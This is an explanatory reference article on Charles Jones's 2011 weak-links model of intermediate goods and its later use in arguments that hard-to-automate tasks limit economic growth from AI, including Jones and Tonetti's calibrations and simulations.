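# Jones's weak-links model and the bottleneck argument about growth from AI

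## Jones's 2011 model of intermediate goods and weak links

The economist Charles I. Jones published the weak-links model in 2011 to help explain why some countries are so much richer than others. In the model, firms depend on goods that other firms make, and some of those goods are hard to replace, so low productivity in a few industries lowers output across the economy. Jones was writing about electricity, transport, theft and business licences in poor countries. Later writers applied the idea to AI, where the hard-to-replace items are tasks that machines cannot yet do.

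By the end of the twentieth century, income per person in the United States was more than 50 times that in Ethiopia or Tanzania. Even the country at the 95th percentile was more than 32 times as rich as the one at the 5th. Jones (2011), in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, looked for a mechanism that could amplify ordinary inefficiencies inside firms and industries into gaps of this size. He left the question of why poor countries have these inefficiencies to the literature on institutions.

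Both parts of the mechanism are old. The first is linkages between industries. Wassily Leontief launched input-output economics, the study of which industries buy from which, in 1936, and Albert Hirschman stressed in 1958 how much linkages matter for development. Growth theorists then mostly left them out of their models. The second part is complementarity, the idea that a failure in one input can spoil the work of all the others. Its best-known statement is Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993).

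### The intermediate goods multiplier

A steel mill sells steel to a car maker, and the car maker sells cars to households. Gross output is the value of everything both firms sell. GDP leaves out the steel, because the price of the car already includes it. Steel here is an intermediate good, something that firms use up in making other goods, and so are electricity and freight. Spending on intermediate goods as a share of gross output is the intermediate goods share, b. (Jones writes it σ, a letter that economists more often keep for the elasticity of substitution, which comes in below.)

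The size of b matters a great deal, and it is easier to measure than much else in the model. Jones (2010), in the manuscript of the same title, used input-output tables for 35 countries from around 2000 and found an average of 52.6%. The share was about 47% in both the United States and India and 68% in China, and it had no apparent relation to income. Jones chose a value of one half for b.

The simplest version of the model has one kind of output:

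Q = A × (K^α × L^(1−α))^(1−b) × X^b

Q is gross output, K capital, L labour and X intermediate goods. The exponent α is capital's share, about 1/3. A is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantities of inputs do not account for. Suppose that firms put a fixed fraction x of gross output back into production, so that X = xQ. Then Q stands on both sides of the equation, and collecting the terms gives

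Q = (A × x^b)^(1/(1−b)) × K^α × L^(1−α).

GDP is the remaining (1−x)Q, so it has the same exponent on A, which is 2 when b = 1/2. In that case, a 1% rise in A raises output by 1%, which provides 1% more intermediate goods. Those goods raise output by another 0.5%, the next round adds 0.25%, and the series sums to 2%.

Capital adds a similar loop. A richer economy invests more, and in the long run its capital stock settles in proportion to its GDP. Replacing K in the equation with a constant times GDP multiplies the exponent on productivity by a further 1/(1−α), or 3/2. The full exponent is therefore 1/((1−α)(1−b)) = 3/2 × 2 = 3, so doubling A multiplies long-run GDP per worker by 2³ = 8. Without intermediate goods, the exponent is only 3/2, and doubling A multiplies GDP per worker by 2.8. If differences in investment and similar factors already make one country four times as rich as another,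 a twofold productivity gap raises the ratio to 11.3 without intermediate goods and to 32 with them.

Jones uses an example of theft to answer the objection that the multiplier is just a change of units. A sceptic could raise this objection because TFP is computed as a residual rather than observed directly, and a twofold gap measured on gross output becomes a fourfold gap measured on GDP. Jones starts instead with a loss that has a definite size at each firm, supposing that thieves take half of what every firm makes and carry it abroad. They take half the steel from the mill, half the cars from the car plant and half the pizzas from the delivery service that uses those cars, so in effect they steal the steel three times. The theft cuts long-run income by a factor of 2.8 if firms use no intermediate goods and by a factor of 8 if b is one half.

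Bribes, taxes and monopoly markups compound in the same way, because each firm along the chain pays them on goods whose price already includes earlier ones. Merging the steel mill into the car company would not remove the problem, because corrupt officials could still confiscate parts moving between plants.

### Complements, substitutes and the weakest link

None of this needs a weak link. The multiplier would be there even if firms could easily swap one input for another.

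Kremer started from the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made one kind, the O-ring seals, malfunction. In his model, a product takes n tasks. A worker of skill q preserves, on average, a fraction q of the product's value at each task. These fractions multiply, so output per worker is proportional to q^n when all workers are equally skilled. A firm cannot replace one skilled worker with several less skilled ones. Firms whose workers rarely make mistakes bid the most for other skilled workers, so skilled workers end up working together, and small differences in skill produce large differences in wages.

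Jones liked Kremer's O-ring story but objected to its algebra. *The Weak Link Theory of Economic Development* (Jones 2007), an early draft of the article, supposes that rich countries never fail at a task and poor ones fail half the time. With five tasks, Kremer's formula gives a 32-fold income gap. Most of that gap comes from increasing returns, because doubling the success rate at every task multiplies output by 32. The O-ring story doesn't require increasing returns. If output is instead the fifth root of the product, a zero at any one task still reduces output to zero, but the gap between the two countries is only twofold.

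To get complementarity without increasing returns, Jones used the CES function, a formula that combines inputs with a constant elasticity of substitution. If z is the quantity of each input, the combined input is

X = (average of z^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), measures how easily one input can replace another. Inputs are complements when σ is below 1. The formula is a power mean, which equals the ordinary average at ρ = 1, the geometric mean at ρ = 0 (σ = 1), and the harmonic mean at ρ = −1 (σ = 1/2). Economists call the geometric mean the Cobb-Douglas case. As ρ falls without limit, σ approaches zero and the mean approaches the smallest z. Economists call this limit the Leontief case, in which inputs combine in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and the scarcest one determines the total.

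The full model has many sectors and uses the CES function twice. Goods are complements (σ below one) when firms buy them from one another, and substitutes (σ above one) when households consume them. Jones's example is computing. A bank or a hospital can hardly run without it, but someone looking for entertainment can watch television or ride a bike instead of playing a computer game.

Suppose first that every sector gets the same amounts of capital, labour and intermediate goods. Aggregate TFP then depends on two averages of the sectors' productivities, one for final goods and one for intermediate goods. The final-goods average lies between the geometric and arithmetic means. The intermediate-goods average lies between the geometric mean and the minimum, and moves towards the minimum as inputs become harder to substitute. In the extreme case, with perfect substitution in consumption, none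 in production and b = 1/2, TFP equals the arithmetic mean times the minimum. Kenya would then be far poorer than the United States if its worst sectors were much less productive than the worst American ones, even if its firms were nearly as efficient on average.

Whether intermediate goods are complements seems to depend on how long firms have to adjust. Peter and Ruane (2026), in *Intermediate Input Substitutability*, studied Indian plants after the tariff cuts of the early 1990s, which permanently changed the relative prices of materials. Over the long run, the plants substituted between eight broad categories of material with an elasticity significantly above 1. Over shorter periods, or when the price changes were temporary, the elasticity was much lower. The long-run result is a problem for a theory that uses complementarity to explain permanent income gaps. It doesn't rule out weak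 links, because a plant that can change its materials may still have no substitute for a road or an export licence.

### How a market strengthens its weak links

An equal split of resources is a convenient benchmark, but Jones admits that it is completely unrealistic. In a market, the scarce input becomes expensive, so capital and labour move into producing it.

Suppose an economy has three sectors with productivities of 1, 1 and 0.1, three units of resources to divide among them, and buyers who need the three products in equal amounts. If each sector gets one unit, the sectors make 1, 1 and 0.1, and buyers can use only 0.1 of each product. The economy does best when the weak sector gets 2.5 units and the other two get 0.25 each, so that all three make 0.25. This output is the harmonic mean of the productivities, 3 ÷ (1 + 1 + 10) = 0.25, rather than the minimum of 0.1, even though buyers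 cannot substitute one product for another.

The same thing happens to a lesser degree when some substitution is possible. When the market allocates resources, the exponent ρ in the average of productivities becomes ρ/(1−ρ), which equals σ−1. However small σ gets, the exponent cannot fall below −1, which corresponds to the harmonic mean.

| Substitution between inputs | Average productivity, equal split | Average productivity, market |
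|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| σ = 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| σ = 0 (Leontief) | 0.10 | 0.25 |

This result is easy to overlook because the proverb about the chain and its weakest link describes the case where resources are split equally. Under a market allocation, the weak link still lowers output, but it does so by absorbing resources. In the Leontief case, five sixths of them go to the bad sector.

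On the consumption side, the market shifts resources in the other direction. If households treat final goods as perfect substitutes, they buy only what the most productive sector makes, so the maximum replaces the ordinary average. For the three sectors above, with b = 1/2, TFP is 1 × 0.25 = 0.25 under the market and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 under the equal split. Two countries with identical technology could therefore differ more than threefold in TFP only because distortions in one keep resources from moving. Jones argues that weak links make countries poor in this way, with theft, regulation or protection preventing the economy from compensating for its weak sectors.

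### The exercise with Chinese and Indian plant data

To quantify the model, Jones needed to know how much productivity and distortions varied within a country, and few people had measured either. He used Hsieh and Klenow's *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India* (2009), which compared manufacturing plants within narrow industries in China, India and the United States. The standard deviation of log plant productivity was 0.84 in the United States and 1.23 in India. The corresponding figures for distortions were 0.45 in the United States and 0.68 in China and India.

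Jones points out that these data are not quite the right ones, because they compare plants within the same sector, while weak links such as electricity and transport lie in different sectors. For the rest, he assumed that the elasticity of substitution is 3 among final goods and 1/2 among intermediate goods, that the poor country loses a fifth of its output to distortions on average, and that in the baseline its plants at the 99th percentile match those of the rich country. Schooling accounts for a further factor of 1.52 in income.

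The table gives the ratio of rich-country to poor-country income per worker, first without intermediate goods and then with them. Amplification is the second ratio divided by the first. The last two columns show the amplification when intermediate goods are easier or harder to substitute than Jones assumed.

| Scenario | Ratio, b = 0 | Ratio, b = 1/2 | Amplification, σ = 1/2 | Amplification, σ = 1 | Amplification, σ ≈ 0.01 |
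|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline | 4.7 | 29.0 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| 2. Same productivities in both countries | 3.4 | 4.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 3. Same spread of productivity (0.84), lower average in poor country | 4.8 | 8.4 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 4. As 3, spread of 0.5 | 4.1 | 7.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 5. Spread of 0.5 in rich country, 0.75 in poor | 4.9 | 16.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| 6. As 5, distortions unrelated to productivity | 3.5 | 14.2 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
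| 7. As 6, no average distortion | 3.1 | 10.3 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.8 |

In the data, American income per worker in 2000 was 8.9 times China's and 14.6 times India's, so the baseline ratio of 29.0 is far too high. Jones suspected measurement error in the plant data. That is reasonable, since a spread of 1.23 would make an Indian plant near the top of the distribution about 137 times as productive as one near the bottom. With the smaller spreads in scenarios 4 to 7, the ratios run from 7.7 to 16.9, which roughly matches the data. But Jones chose those spreads himself, so the fit shows little more than that the mechanism is large enough to matter.

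Weak links add little to the amplification, most of which comes from the multiplier, which does not require complementarity. In the baseline, moving from Cobb-Douglas to nearly fixed proportions raises the amplification from 5.5 to 6.8. The largest proportional effect is in scenario 6, where it rises from 3.4 to 4.9. In scenarios 2, 3 and 4, stronger complementarity reduces the amplification.

In all three of those scenarios, productivity is equally spread out in the rich and the poor country, so the countries differ mainly in their distortions. This matters because complementarity between inputs affects productivity losses and distortions differently. Osotimehin and Popov (2020), in *Misallocation and Intersectoral Linkages*, show that when inputs are complements, a fall in one sector's productivity does more harm, but a distortion of prices does less, because firms that cannot substitute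 hardly change what they buy. In an example from Clement (2020), *How linkages do, and don't, spread economic distortions*, a soap maker's recipe fixes the blend of oil and fragrance, so a markup on fragrance raises the firm's costs but doesn't change the recipe. Jones had varied productivity and distortions together, so the two effects partly hid each other.

Osotimehin and Popov also used industry data for 35 countries to estimate how much productivity each country loses to monopoly markups. Links between sectors multiplied the loss by 3.3 under Cobb-Douglas but by only 1.8 with realistically low substitution. When the distortions fell on capital and labour alone, the links reduced the loss by a fifth. The journal version (Osotimehin and Popov, 2023) adds that substitutability does not always affect the loss in the same direction, and that low substitutability reduces the loss when distortions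 are moderate. Even so, the exponent of 3 looks like a poor guide to how much any particular distortion reduces productivity.

Jones had scaled back his claims by the time of publication. In the 2007 draft, which had "weak link" in its title, he put complementarity first and wrote that the model "can easily generate 50-fold aggregate income differences". He repeated the phrase in a 2008 working paper, *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*. In the published abstract, he put the multiplier first and wrote only of "bringing us closer to understanding" the income gaps.

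### Why there is no magic bullet

Jones also uses complementarity to explain why development is hard despite a large multiplier, and the size of the income ratios matters less to this argument. If small improvements in productivity have enormous long-run effects, development should be easy, and some government experimenting with policy should already have found a reform that achieves it. Jones replies that a chain may have many weak links, so fixing one or two leaves it about as weak as before.

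In an economy with ten input sectors and no substitution between them, average productivity is the harmonic mean of the sectors' productivities. If every sector has productivity 0.1, the average is also 0.1. Raising one sector to 1 lifts the average to 0.11, a gain of 10%, compared with 26% under Cobb-Douglas. Raising nine sectors to 1 lifts the average to only 0.53, and raising the tenth lifts it to 1. Jones suggested in the 2007 draft that fixing the last bottleneck in this way might help explain growth miracles.

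Some reforms improve many links at once. Multinational firms bring their own know-how, equipment and access to foreign markets, and Jones notes that they have often done well in poor countries when they control as much as possible themselves, as in Mexico's maquiladora factories and the special economic zones of China and India. Trade also helps because a country can import what it makes badly, but some weak links remain because contract enforcement and local road networks can't be imported.

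The same arithmetic limits the gains from improving the strong links. If nine of the ten sectors have a productivity of 1, making those nine infinitely productive would raise the average from 0.53 to 1. Raising only the tenth sector's productivity to 1 would have the same effect. Economists later applied this point about strong links to AI.

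## The argument that hard-to-automate tasks limit growth from AI

The argument about AI replaces the goods in Jones's 2011 model with tasks, meaning pieces of work that either a person or a machine can do. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, made the switch almost in passing. They started from a model of automation that the economist Joseph Zeira published in 1998, in which output is a product of n inputs, each raised to some power:

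Y = A × X₁^α₁ × X₂^α₂ × … × Xₙ^αₙ

Zeira thought of the X's as intermediate goods. Aghion and colleagues called them tasks and wrote that "both interpretations have merit". Labour does a task until someone finds a way to automate it, after which capital can do it instead.

Zeira's formula is the Cobb-Douglas case (σ = 1), with exponents that add up to one. Capital's share of income equals the combined exponent of the automated tasks, so the formula predicts that each newly automated task will raise that share and permanently speed up growth. But automation has been going on for about two hundred years, and both growth and capital's share were roughly stable in the United States for most of the twentieth century.

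### From goods to tasks

Aghion and colleagues dealt with this by making the tasks complements. They replaced Zeira's formula with a CES function whose elasticity of substitution, σ, is below one, and called it a "weak link" production function. This change introduces Baumol's cost disease. William Baumol observed in 1967 that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of GDP while slower sectors expand. Machines make an automated task cheap and plentiful, but buyers can't use much more of it without more of everything else, so they spend less on it.

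Capital's share of income therefore rises when machines take over more tasks, and falls when the tasks they already do become cheaper. In one of the chapter's examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. The share of tasks done by people approaches zero, but people still earn about two thirds of GDP, and the economy grows at a steady rate. Growth can thus stay ordinary even when almost all tasks are automated. The chapter leaves open the possibility of explosive growth if AI fully automates both the production of goods and the discovery of ideas.

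Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, developed this into a model that they could fit to American data. In their draft of March 2026, output is a CES combination of tasks with σ below one, and the output of each task i is

Yᵢ = (machine productivity × capital) + (labour productivity × labour),

with separate productivities for every task. Within a task, machines and people are perfect substitutes, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Between tasks there is little substitution. A machine can replace a typist, but no amount of typing will replace a missing electrician.

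Jones and Tonetti keep the list of tasks fixed and treat inventions as new procedures for old tasks. Farmers, for example, have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor guided by GPS. Adding tasks would have an odd effect in a model of complements, because each new task could hold back production. Jones and Tonetti also tried a version in which people invent new varieties of goods, which made the model much more complicated but left many of the predictions the same.

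In a January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti wrote that the 2019 chapter had called this feature "bottlenecks" and that they preferred "weak links". The chapter had used both ideas, though, and writers on AI treat the two terms as interchangeable.

### What happened to the multiplier

Jones and Tonetti kept complementarity from the 2011 model but dropped intermediate goods. Firms in their model use only capital and labour, so the model has no b and no multiplier.

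Doubling their results to add the multiplier would count it twice. They measure productivity by value added, which is output minus the goods that firms buy from one another, and gains measured this way already include the multiplier. In the American private business sector, value-added TFP grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023, including whatever the links between firms contributed.

Complementarity added little to the income gaps in Jones's 2011 exercise, but the argument about AI relies on it entirely, so the results depend heavily on the value of σ.

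### Infinite productivity at some tasks

Jones and Tonetti begin with an extreme case in which machines become infinitely productive at a set of tasks and nothing else changes. These tasks have cost share s, the fraction of GDP now paid for them.

The exponent ρ in the CES function equals (σ−1)/σ, so it is negative here. The function makes Y^ρ the sum of two terms, one for the tasks that AI takes over and one for all the others. In a competitive market, each term's fraction of the sum equals the cost share of those tasks. With initial GDP set to 1, the sum is

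1 = s + (1−s).

When the output of the first set of tasks becomes infinite, its term falls to zero, because it is a quantity raised to a negative power. The other term stays at 1−s. The new level of output therefore satisfies Y^ρ = 1−s, and output rises by the factor

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. Labour earns two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of that pays for work that someone could do remotely with a computer, which gives s = 1/3 for cognitive work.

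| Elasticity of substitution | Gain in GDP, software (s = 2%) | Gain in GDP, cognitive work (s = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% |
| σ = 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| σ = 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| σ = 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3 in the March draft. At that value, a machine that could do a third of the economy's work instantly and in any quantity would make the country about a fifth richer. (The draft gives the gain for cognitive work as 18%, a rounding error.) Even infinite productivity at tasks that account for 95% of costs would multiply output by only 3.6. The remaining 5% might be jobs like looking after a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class, which Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing for at least several decades.

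If σ were 1 or more, infinite productivity at any task would make output infinite, so unlimited free software would be enough to make everyone infinitely rich. That is a good reason to doubt that σ is so high, but it doesn't help much in choosing between 0.3 and 0.75.

For σ = 1/2, the factor is 1/(1−s), which has the same form as Amdahl's law in computing. Under that law, if a fraction f of a job can't be sped up, the whole job can become at most 1/f times as fast, however much the rest speeds up. *AI's most important number has never been measured* traces the law to a 1967 paper on parallel processors.

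### The two versions of Jones's essay

Jones presented the argument to a wider audience in an essay, published as the working paper *A.I. and Our Economic Future* in January 2026 and in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* that summer. His main illustration is the desktop computer. In the working paper, he points out that each of us has access to 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive (Jones 2026). Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert.

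The gain that readers reported from automating cognitive labour fell considerably between the two versions of the essay. *The Compounding Fail*, a newsletter article about the early version, puts the gain at roughly 50% of GDP, which is what the formula gives for σ = 1/2 and s = 1/3. In the published version, Jones still introduces weak links with σ = 1/2 and the factor 1/(1−s), but Conversable Economist, a blog by the journal's managing editor, reports a gain of 19% from replacing all cognitive labour.

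With σ = 1/2, a gain of 19% requires cognitive work to be only 16% of GDP. The gain does fit σ = 0.3 with s = 1/3, the combination in the March draft, and σ = 0.2 with s = 1/2, which matches the blog's description of cognitive labour as 50% of economic inputs. Either combination is plausible, because Jones and Tonetti lowered σ during the year. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that they used 0.2 in July. Neely's *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not* (2026) cites figures from a later version that also imply 0.2. Jones and Tonetti issued their latest version through the National Bureau of Economic Research on 23 November.

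The drop from 50% to 19% came from the choice of parameters, whichever combination Jones used, since AI is infinitely productive at cognitive work in both cases.

### Evidence on the elasticity of substitution

Nobody has measured σ directly, because national accounts don't record the output of individual tasks. Jones and Tonetti rely instead on a related number that economists have estimated many times, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. They cite a mean of 0.3 from a literature survey by Gechert and colleagues (2022), estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 by Oberfield and Raval (2021), and estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 by Young (2025).

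They treat these numbers as an upper bound on σ. When wages rise relative to the cost of machines, firms can respond in two ways. They can shift the mix of tasks toward those that machines do, and σ measures how easily they can do this. They can also move some tasks from people to machines, which are perfect substitutes within a task. The estimates include both responses, so σ must be lower than the estimates.

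This is a strong argument that σ is below one but a weaker one for any particular value. Oberfield and Raval's estimates would allow a σ of up to 0.7, at which the gain from automating cognitive work is 158%. But if the mean of 0.3 is right, σ should be lower still, and the 19% figure is too high.

The gap between the two elasticities may be especially large for AI. Lashkari, Li and colleagues, in *AI, scale and task-based theories of automation*, model firms that must pay a fixed cost to train a computer-vision system for a task before they can use it cheaply. In their projections, the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI starts above one and falls below one as automation spreads. The high early value is compatible with a low σ because it also reflects firms handing tasks over to AI. But data from the early years of AI adoption could make the weak links look less binding than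 they are.

Jones and Tonetti also cite evidence from computers. In a CES function with σ below one, a set of tasks earns a smaller share of GDP as its output becomes more plentiful relative to everything else. Computers' share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. Since 2000 it has fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. They regard this as exactly what one would expect if σ is below one.

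The economist John Quiggin interprets the same history differently. He writes in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026) that for decades the elasticity of demand for computation has been so close to one that information technology's share of the economy has stayed broadly constant.

The size of the fall is consistent with both views. Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, implies roughly a 4,000-fold rise over 24 years. If the output of computers rose that much relative to GDP and they did the same tasks throughout, the fall in their income share from 4.3% to 3.0% would imply a σ of about 0.96. With a σ of 0.3, the share would have fallen to almost zero.

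The true σ is probably well below 0.96. Computers have taken over many new tasks since 2000, which raises their share of income, and 4,000 times as many transistors surely don't do 4,000 times as much useful work. It is hard to say how far below 0.96 σ is without knowing how many tasks computers took over. The falling share supports the claim that computing has complements, but it isn't enough to show that σ is 0.3 rather than, say, 0.7.

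### What happens to the workers

The formula also assumes that "nothing else changes." If AI took over all cognitive work, half of the workforce (measured by pay) would be left idle under this assumption. But a market normally responds to a weak link by moving resources into it, as the three-sector example in the 2011 model showed.

The size of this effect is easy to work out, although the figures that follow are this reference's own calculation and not Jones and Tonetti's. Divide GDP into three equal parts, which pay for cognitive labour, other labour and capital. AI then becomes infinitely productive at the cognitive tasks, and the workers it displaces move into the remaining human tasks, where they double the amount of labour. Output rises by the factor

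(1/3 + (1/3) × 2^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

Even at σ = 0.2, the gain rises from 11% to 30%. It rises from 19% to 48% at σ = 0.3 and from 50% to 100% at σ = 0.5.

The calculation assumes that the displaced workers can do the remaining tasks as well as the people who already do them. But accountants would need years of training to become electricians, and some would never manage it, so at first the true figure would be between the two.

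Later it could be higher than both, because the calculation also holds the capital stock fixed. With twice as many people in the remaining jobs, buildings and equipment become scarce. At σ = 0.3, each unit of capital would earn 3.7 times as much as before, giving firms a strong reason to invest. If capital eventually grew in proportion to GDP, as it does in the long run in the 2011 model, output would reach about 2.7 times its original level. The 19% gain is best seen as the immediate effect, before workers or capital have time to adjust.

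How quickly workers find other jobs is central to a later model by Korinek, Jones and colleagues, in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026). They wrote it at the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, where Jones has worked since the end of June while on leave from Stanford. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Reassignment is far from complete, with nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed, but GDP growth still rises to 15% a year.

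Jones and Tonetti's main results do not depend on idle workers either. They use the infinite-automation formula only to introduce a dynamic model, in which firms move labour and capital between tasks as costs change and the capital stock grows through investment. When they fit this model to the private business sector, growth still accelerates slowly, because people continue to do some essential tasks and improve at them much more slowly than machines do.

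## How fast growth accelerates in Jones and Tonetti's simulations

Jones and Tonetti used American history to estimate how quickly machines take over tasks from people and how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. With these estimates, they ran their dynamic model forward from 2020 to project growth. They have revised the results several times, and the figures below come from the March 2026 draft, with σ at 0.3.

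### What past automation contributed

A firm hands a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker. Suppose a worker welds a car door for $10, and the cost of using a robot has been falling and reaches $10 this year. The firm saves nothing on the day it switches. But if the robot's cost keeps falling by 4% a year and the worker's would have stayed the same, the weld costs $6.65 after ten years. The switch itself therefore adds nothing to TFP. The gain comes afterward, because machines improve faster than people.

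The share of growth credited to automation therefore depends partly on how growth is attributed. Jones and Tonetti compare this to measuring how much growth comes from new firms. New firms account for very little growth if Apple and Google count as new only in their first year, but for a great deal if everything they did afterwards counts too.

Jones and Tonetti split TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

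The first part of growth is the baseline, which is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus other influences on productivity such as better products. The second part is the extra boost from machines. This boost applies only to the tasks that machines do. Those tasks' share of costs is capital's share of income, which averaged 35% in American private business between 1950 and 2023.

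The automation rate makes it possible to separate the two parts. Labour productivity, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, grew by 2.3% a year. Some of this growth came from automation, which let the same workforce put more labour into each remaining weak link. In the model, this effect equals the automation rate divided by 1−σ, so an automation rate of 1.7% a year contributes 2.4%, leaving about −0.1% for baseline growth. TFP grew by 1.2% a year, and nearly all of that has to come from machines improving faster than people. Because this boost applies to only 35% of the economy, machines must improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

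The official TFP figures already exclude the gains from more schooling, so a baseline of roughly zero is less odd than it first looks. Jones and Tonetti think that a graduate today, without a computer, would probably not be much better at inverting matrices or writing essays than a graduate in 1950.

The 3.6 points are a minimum because Jones and Tonetti assume that newly automated tasks use at least as much labour, on average, as the tasks that people keep. They base this on Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and the reverse. People are slow at long calculations and good at walking, so machines should take over the calculations first.

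Jones and Tonetti then asked what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but had taken on no new tasks after 1950. Because of Baumol's cost disease, capital's share of income would have been close to zero by 2023 instead of 42%, so better machines would have added very little to productivity by then. The economy would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth. For single industries, the simulations stop automation in 1987, and the losses are smaller partly because they have less time to build up. Motor vehicles lose 57%, retail 50% and computers 20%. The exercise assumes that engineers would have improved machines just as fast without new tasks to use them on, which Jones and Tonetti admit may not be true.

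### Asking ChatGPT about automation since 1950

Most of these results depend on the automation rate, which Jones and Tonetti estimated using Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches for sources and writes up what it finds. They had considered hiring research assistants to review the literature on each industry instead. They first asked Deep Research to list at least 100 essential tasks in an industry. People had to be able to do each task in principle, and the industry had to need it both in 1950 and today. They then asked what share of each task was done by machines in a series of years about a decade apart, and averaged the answers with equal weights.

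For private business, this put the automated share of tasks at 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The share left to people fell from 67% to 19%, an average decline of 1.7% a year.

It is hard to know how far to trust a figure like 33% for 1950. The motor industry prompt, printed in the draft's appendix, includes an instruction to consider "the fraction of farms that have automated the task", evidently left over from the agriculture prompt. The lists also omit tasks that appeared after 1950, such as repairing computers. If people do most of these newer tasks, machines do less than 81% of today's work. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. By March they planned to repeat the exercise many times and calculate standard errors, which would show how consistent the tool is but not how accurate.

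The table gives their results for private business under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Baseline growth (at most) | Machines' lead over people (at least) | TFP growth lost since 1950 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 0.4% | 2.2 points | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 | −0.1% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | −0.9% | 6.2 points | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, automation rate halved | 1.1% | 0.1 points | not given |

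A loss of 134% means TFP would have fallen without further automation. Past automation matters more when σ is higher, because the formula then attributes more of the growth in labour productivity to it. But it accounts for more than half of TFP growth even at σ = 0.1, so this conclusion doesn't depend on the exact elasticity.

The result depends on ChatGPT's answers. Halving the automation rate cuts the machines' minimum lead from 3.6 points to 0.1. An error of that size is easy to imagine, because the rate would be half as high if machines did 64% of tasks in 2023 rather than 81%, starting from the same 33% in 1950. Jones and Tonetti give no figure for lost growth in this case, but with a lead of 0.1 points the guaranteed loss could be only about 3% of TFP growth. Since 0.1 is a minimum, machines might still have improved much faster than people, but the accounting would no longer be evidence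 that they did.

### The loop from ideas to growth

In the forward-looking model, the automation rate depends on research instead of being fixed. A constant fraction of output pays for research, which produces ideas. Ideas improve machines much more than they improve people, so machines take over more tasks. Output rises, and research rises with it. Jones and Tonetti call this loop a flywheel.

Research in the model uses ordinary goods rather than scientists' time, so whenever machines take over tasks in making goods, they also take over tasks in research. The equations don't treat AI separately, because Jones and Tonetti see it as the latest stage of automation, which has been going on for at least a century.

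Weak links slow the loop, and so does the growing difficulty of finding ideas:

growth rate of ideas = constant × research ÷ (stock of ideas)³

When the stock of ideas doubles, the next 1% gain takes eight times as much research. Jones and Tonetti took this figure from earlier work on research productivity. They had less evidence for the rate at which people improve at their tasks, and set it at 0.5% a year by "introspection".

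How fast growth accelerates in the simulations depends mainly on how much new ideas improve machines, and Jones and Tonetti consider two possibilities. In the business calibration, machines start with a 3.6-point lead over people, the same lead they have had in American private business since 1950, so AI continues the historical pattern. In the computer calibration, machines throughout the economy start with a 9.5-point lead, as in the computer industry between 1987 and 2017.

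| | Business calibration | Computer calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Initial automation rate | 1.7% a year | 4% a year |
| Growth at the start (2020) | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth in 2040 | 2.2% | 9.6% |
| Income per person in 2040 | 3% above trend | 2.4 times trend |
| Income per person in 2060 | 13% above trend | infinite, unless some tasks always need people |

In the business calibration, people in 2060 have the income that steady 2% growth would have given them in 2066. Growth is still below 3% a year in 2080.

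In the computer calibration, growth exceeds 6% by 2030, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. No real economy could do this. The model allows it because it has no land, energy or raw materials that could run short, so once machines have effectively replaced people, nothing limits output. The dates also need some care, because growth in this calibration jumps to 4.2% in 2020, which didn't happen in the United States. It is safer to say that income becomes infinite about 40 years after machines everywhere begin to improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

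Jones and Tonetti describe the calibrations as two extremes and expect the real transition to be a mix of both. The 9.5-point figure is the record of one industry before 2017 and includes no measurement of what AI systems can now do, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a ceiling.

### Three endings

Past data can't show whether machines will ever be able to do everything, so Jones and Tonetti ran each calibration with three different assumptions about how much machines can eventually do.

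If machines can eventually do every task, they take over the last task still done by people at a finite date. Output then depends on capital alone, capital earns all the income, and growth explodes.

If 3% of tasks always need people, growth speeds up for a long time, then falls towards 0.5% a year as the human tasks come to limit it. Workers end up earning almost all of GDP although they do only 3% of the tasks, because their work is the only thing still scarce.

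The baseline lies between these cases. The share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, and capital's share of income settles at about 36%. Whether growth explodes depends on the strength of the loop.

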